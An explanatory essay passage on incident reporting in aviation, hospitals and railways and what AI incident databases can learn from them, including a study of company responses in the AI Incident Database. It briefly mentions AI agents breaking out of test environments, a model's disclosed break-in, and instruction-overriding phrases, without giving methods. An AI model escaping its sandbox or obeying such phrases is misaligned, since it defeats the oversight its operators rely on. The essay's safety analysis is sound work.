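This is why API's scheme counts releases separately from ordinary workplace injuries. Small releases can warn of large ones, as the accident pyramid suggests, since a small propane leak can reveal a corroded pipe that might later cause a large leak. But separate counts don't establish a fixed ratio of small to large releases, because recorded ratios can depend more on what people report than on what happens, as in the European database of chemical accidents.

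The Washington figures have the same problem. Airliners carry a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. Near Reagan airport, it did so 13.9 times per 10,000 flights, compared with a national average of 21.7, and the airport ranked 114th of 257. Reagan was safer than average by this measure, but the measure left out the most dangerous part of the approach. The system is designed not to give these instructions to a descending aircraft below 900 feet, because too many would be false alarms, and the collision happened at about 280 feet.

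An AI company could make BP's mistake with its own records. If it halved the number of invented legal citations in its chatbot's answers, its incident count would fall. But an agent might be just as likely to break out of a test environment, because the two failures have little in common.

### Hospitals and railways copy aviation

In 2000 a British government report, *An Organisation with a Memory*, presented aviation as a model for the National Health Service. Three years later, a national reporting system opened for England and Wales. By the late 2010s it was collecting about two million reports a year, roughly sixteen times as many as NASA's system receives.

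The health service's reporting system succeeded in collecting reports. But Carl Macrae, who has studied safety in both airlines and hospitals, argued in *The Problem with Incident Reporting* (2016) that the health service had become better at gathering reports than at learning from them. Airlines use a report as a reason to investigate, while hospitals often treated the number of reports as an achievement in itself. Hospital staff who filed reports might never hear what came of them.

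The volume of reports made this worse. National reviewers could individually read only the reports of deaths and severe harm. Most near misses were therefore just counted, although these were the events that the aviation model was supposed to make useful. The totals were also a poor measure of danger. *From Incidents to Insights*, citing Macrae, says that such data usually reflect how people report more than how often incidents occur.

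In 2007 the US Federal Railroad Administration began testing confidential close-call reporting at a few sites. At each site, a team of workers, managers and agency officials read the reports and recommended changes. The evaluators used interviews, staff surveys and safety statistics, so they could examine whether the recommendations had led to changes and whether accidents had fallen.

At the midpoint of the trial, one site was moving about 31% more rail cars between incidents than before, which means about 24% fewer incidents per car moved. The evaluators also reported better relations between workers and managers.

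This is some of the most direct evidence that close-call reporting can reduce accidents, but it comes from one site that had volunteered. Managers and unions who agree to such a trial may already be more willing than others to fix problems. The trial also can't separate the effect of the reports from that of the team, which gave people who rarely cooperated a reason to meet. That distinction may not matter much to a railway that wants fewer accidents, but it matters to someone who plans to copy the database without the team.

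These cases suggest that reporting is most likely to help when the reports are read by someone with the time and authority to act on them, though a few cases can't establish a general rule. The railway site had few enough reports to discuss, and people who could change the site's rules took part in the discussion. The health service had far more reports than anyone could follow up. In Washington, controllers understood the danger but could not move the route.

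### How organisations respond to recorded AI harms

Since 2023, editors of the AI Incident Database have tagged responses to incidents, hoping that developers and the organisations using their systems would explain what went wrong. *From Incidents to Insights* examines how well this worked. Isabel Richards, Claire Benn and Miri Zilka analysed the 962 incidents in the database on 10 March 2025, along with 4,743 news articles and other reports about them.

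Editors tagged 163 of these reports, covering 48 incidents, as responses. The tag was meant for official responses from an organisation responsible for the system, but only five reports fit that description. The others included statements that journalists had requested, and reactions from victims, legislators and other outsiders.

None of the five official responses had enough technical detail for another developer to learn from, though in each case the organisation said it would improve. After Microsoft's chatbot Tay posted racist messages in 2016, the company published a blog post about learning from Tay's introduction. After a security robot ran into a 16-month-old boy in a shopping centre, the operator released its first "field incident report". Google admitted that its Gemini chatbot had produced inaccurate historical images.

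When journalists asked questions, companies often blamed someone else. For example, a hospital's software for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, had made far more errors than advertised. The developer's spokesperson said customers could adjust the model to their own practice. Even if this was true, another hospital couldn't learn from it which adjustment to make.

Knowing who was responsible also did little to prompt a response. The same organisation had developed and used the system in about 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a tagged response. Both the developer and the user were unknown in 9.4% of all incidents, but in 29% of those with a response. Most of these involved deepfakes. With no company to hold responsible, parents, schools and legislators responded instead, for example by calling for new laws after pupils in New Jersey circulated fake nude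 images of their classmates.

Companies may respond more seriously when the victim is powerful. Microsoft opened a formal inquiry within a month when one of its systems harmed another organisation, but responded to users of its chatbot Tay with a blog post. The researchers call their evidence tentative because it rests on a few cases.

These findings cover what the database had captured by early 2025, and some companies have since disclosed much more. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of what their agents did and which safeguards failed. These would probably have counted as official responses, and they contain the kind of detail that earlier responses lacked. But they come from two of the largest developers, after incidents that had attracted unusual attention. A small company whose hiring software wrongly rejects applicants is under much less pressure to explain what happened.

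### Has a database prevented a repeat?

*From Incidents to Insights* describes no study that tests whether an AI incident database has prevented an incident from recurring. Researchers have used the records to classify software bugs, compare ethical problems and decide which risks deserve attention. In one study, undergraduates who worked with the database gained a better understanding of AI harms and a greater sense of urgency, but nobody checked whether they went on to build safer systems in their jobs.

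Macrae identified 24 sources of risk by studying a single failure, the first fatal collision between a self-driving car and a pedestrian. Some were technical, and others were in the company's organisation and culture. Macrae could carry out this analysis because official investigators had examined the crash and published their evidence. Most incidents in the AI Incident Database have not been investigated in this way.

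Recording a failure isn't enough to stop it, since some harms have clearly recurred after people recorded them. The database contains 41 incidents in one group of Tesla crashes, several of them involving parked emergency vehicles. The record may still have helped, because nobody knows how many crashes there would have been without it.

Changes after a reported incident can also have causes other than the report. Detroit's police announced new safeguards for facial recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit. The arrests are in the database, but the lawsuit is more likely than the entries to have led to the change.

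Prevented incidents don't appear in the news, so a fair test of an incident database would need a comparison. Researchers could give the relevant incident records to half of a group of similar development teams before launch, then count the known failures remaining in each team's product. Testing every product with the same inputs would remove the need for usage data, which companies rarely publish. If the teams with the records left fewer known failures, that would be direct evidence in favour of the database. This experiment would cost much less than a comparable one with airlines.

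### Lessons expire quickly, but fixes can spread quickly

The NTSB took almost exactly a year to investigate the Washington collision. Its findings are still useful because the same types of aircraft still fly with the same kinds of equipment. A year-long investigation of an AI model might finish after the developer had replaced that model more than once. Anthropic reported its experiments on Mythos 5 in September 2026, two months after first disclosing that model's break-in, and could already compare the model with its successor.

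A lesson about one model's weakness can be out of date before anyone else reads it. For example, a phrase that makes one version of a chatbot ignore its instructions may have no effect on the next. Lessons about a model's surroundings should last longer. If staff wrongly believe an internet connection is closed, any agent can use it, whichever model version it runs on.

AI developers can make repairs faster than airlines can. The equipment that might have warned the airliner's crew has to be installed in each aircraft separately, and somebody has to pay for every installation. A company that runs a model on its own servers can block a dangerous connection or add a filter for all its users on the same day. One good report could therefore protect millions of people more quickly than a report about a cockpit display could.

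Fixing faults after they are reported works best for the safeguards around an AI model, because faults that come from training are harder to remove. The fixes also don't reach copies of the model that people have already downloaded.

An update can give every copy of a model the same flaw at once, just as it can deliver a fix, whereas pilots who fly the same type of aircraft rarely all make the same mistake in the same hour. At its peak rate, Grok's image generator would have produced about 160,000 non-consensual sexualised images in a full day. A database that records such a fault only after journalists write about it is too slow to limit the harm, though it can help prevent the next fault.

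Old records can still serve as test data, as the editors of the AI Incident Database hoped. The software that mistranslated "good morning" may no longer be in use, but a developer can test a new model on the same greeting in seconds. If the model translates it correctly, the developer knows only that the model doesn't make this particular mistake.
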